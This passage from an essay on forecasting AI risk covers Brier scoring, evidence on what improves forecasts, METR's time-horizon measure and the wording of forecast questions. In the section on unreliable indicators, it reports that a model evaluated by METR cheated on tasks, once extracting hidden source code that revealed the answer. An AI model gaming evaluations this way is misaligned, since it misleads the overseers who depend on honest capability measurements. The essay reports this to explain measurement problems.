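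A 40% chance over five months is roughly a 10% chance each month, so the probability falls as the deadline approaches. The last column gives the squared error used in the Brier score, calculated from the actual answer, which was yes.

| Review | What had happened | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The alliance's warning | 40% | 0.36 |
| 5 August | No report | 34% | 0.44 |
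| 5 September | No report | 26% | 0.55 |
| 5 October | No report | 18% | 0.67 |
| 5 November | The head of the NCSC had forecast an unprecedented rise | 40% | 0.36 |

By November the quiet months had reduced the estimate to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The official's forecast then raised the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. Later that month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The council's Brier score was 0.48, which is poor, since saying 50% every month would have scored 0.25.

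One result can't show that the first estimate was wrong, but the monthly reductions are easier to fault. The NCSC dated the rise from September, so the council was lowering its estimate while the attacks were increasing. Because official reports lag behind events, the next record should lower the estimate by less after a quiet month.

The council's response proved better than the forecast. The council had introduced two-step login and tested its backups in July because the estimated probability was 40%, and both precautions were in place when the attacks increased. The estimate never reached 60%, so the council didn't pay for overnight monitoring. That was probably sensible, because the NCSC thought good basic practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

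The council's next question could be whether cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will exceed $31 billion for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the 2025 losses at nearly $21 billion. Its median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's total includes plenty of fraud that involves no AI, but it doesn't depend on how an official describes a trend.

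### What improves forecasts

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, describes experiments from the first two years, in which the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams.

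The training took less than an hour and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues later found that, over four years of the tournament, it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, which would turn a score of 0.20 into about 0.18. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Mellers, and Dan Gardner report a larger gain from teamwork in *Superforecasting* (2015), with teams 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project also grouped its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which did better still, though selection accounts for part of their advantage.

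The project then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Tetlock and Gardner report that these combined forecasts beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Pushing the result towards an extreme makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If two people start from even odds and each reaches 70% (odds of 7 to 3) on separate evidence, the evidence together gives odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. Forecasters of AI risk mostly read the same papers, so pushing their average towards an extreme would count the same evidence repeatedly.

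Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that the tournament's more accurate forecasters tended to revise often and in small steps.

A person working alone can consider the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. The students usually found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and telling them to be fair didn't help. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had been the opposite. The gain is smaller for numerical estimates. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had people guess the dates of historical events, imagine that they were wrong, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses cut the error by about 4%, whereas a second guess without that exercise hardly helped.

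Someone who took OpenAI's cancelled release in September as proof of danger could apply this exercise by asking what they would have concluded if the company had gone ahead. If both decisions would have increased their worry equally, neither decision is evidence of danger.

These methods have a track record only on fairly short-run questions, since most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. This suggests that long-range skill exists on some subjects, but no experiment has shown that training or teamwork improves forecasts that look decades ahead. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, months of debate barely moved the long-run estimates. People can use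 the methods most confidently to forecast near-term signs, such as what AI will be able to do next year.

### Testing forecasts with METR's time horizon

One such sign is the time horizon, a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR, which explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on most of its software tasks. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. It measures how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the model works.

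When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast was low even before that result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, based on METR's data. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to 5.9 hours by 31 December. A forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of 216 days, close to the older long-run figure of about 210 days.

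On 6 October, METR's data file still listed the May result as the highest 80% horizon, with a likely range of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and had no figures for several newer models. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, METR's headline measure, the 80% horizon is probably between 4 and 10 hours, because it has recently been four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon.

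Forecasters should have changed two numbers in May. The forecast for the end of the year should have risen from 3.4 hours to between 6 and 11. The lower figure continues the trend from April's 1.5 hours, and the upper one continues it from the new result of 3.1 hours. The date for eight-hour tasks needed a larger change. The median expert expected models to succeed at these tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Growing from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, which at the recent pace would end around 1 November 2026. Starting from 1.6 hours, the bottom of the likely range, would move that date only to March 2027. Forecasters who kept the 2030 date therefore needed a reason to expect a sharp slowdown.

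The probability of serious harm should have moved much less, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. In the November update, models also designed evaluations for METR's researchers, but the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the benchmark with the companies' records of their own staff's work. At 80% success, the benchmark's estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which was about nine minutes. A forecaster whose fears depend on AI doing messy work unsupervised should therefore watch the internal figures too.

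Another quick check on a forecast gave the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still far too low, but each extra problem solved adds almost seven points to the score.

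### Revising in public

Cotra's revision of her AI forecast is a good example of how to update a judgement. In January 2026, she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. When a model reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote that she had been much too conservative and raised her estimate to over 100 hours. Besides that noisy figure, she had evidence that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once and that agents elsewhere were finishing large, well-specified projects.

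Her revision may have gone too far. The November figure of a work week, or about 40 hours, is at the top of her first range and well short of 100. The comparison isn't quite fair, since she was predicting what models could do and doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure it. But she wrote down both forecasts and her reasons, so readers can check them.

The absence of expected evidence should count as well. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

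### When an indicator stops working

An indicator can become unreliable when people need it most. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

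The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, a rise from two hours to four is still a doubling. But doublings may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

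Anyone forecasting the time horizon should therefore name the version of the test, state how they will count cheating, and choose a second indicator in case METR stops publishing the first.

### The order that didn't count

The US order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much a question's wording matters. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when a major government would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The order did not resolve the question because both models were already public. The median expert had given a 25% chance of such a restriction by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

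The institute applied its rule correctly, but anyone using the forecast to judge whether governments would step in would have missed an important case. Even if the order had come before the launch, the forecast might have been hard to score. The order was an export-control directive, so people could have disputed whether its grounds were "safety" and whether barring only foreigners restricts a public release.

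Before asking for forecasts, the author of a question can test the wording on imagined cases:

| Event | Restricts an initial release? | Restricts access to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A government bans a model before launch | Yes | Yes |
| A government bars foreigners from a model already in use | No | Yes |
| A government privately asks a company to wait, and it does | Unclear | Unclear |
| A company delays a model on its own initiative | No | No |

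The second row is a reason to ask two questions instead of one. The third shows that both questions need to state whether an informal request counts. "By 2030" also needs an exact date, since some readers will take it to mean the start of the year and others the end.

A near miss should still change the forecast, though not necessarily by much. The June order showed that a major government was willing to restrict a leading model. But forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it, and the order fits that argument too.

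### How the record goes wrong

| Failure | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Worry that never falls | Every review raises the probability or leaves it alone, even when the expected warning signs don't appear | Write down in advance how far a year without those signs will lower it |
| Worry that resets with each news story | The probability jumps after headlines and drifts back, with no new data on incidents | Wait for the next review unless the story is on the list of events that justify an extra one, and check whether it repeats evidence already counted |
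| Predictions too vague to fail | Two people given the same outcome disagree about whether the prediction came true | Add a date, a threshold and a source, and test the wording on imagined cases |
| Dismissing every warning because an earlier one failed | The answer is the same whatever the mechanism or evidence | Write each dismissal as a probability, score it, and keep a list of the dangers it missed |
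| Updating only on shocks | Nothing changes for months, then the estimate lurches, although the indicator has been moving steadily | At each review, compare the indicator with the path the forecast implied, and adjust in small steps |
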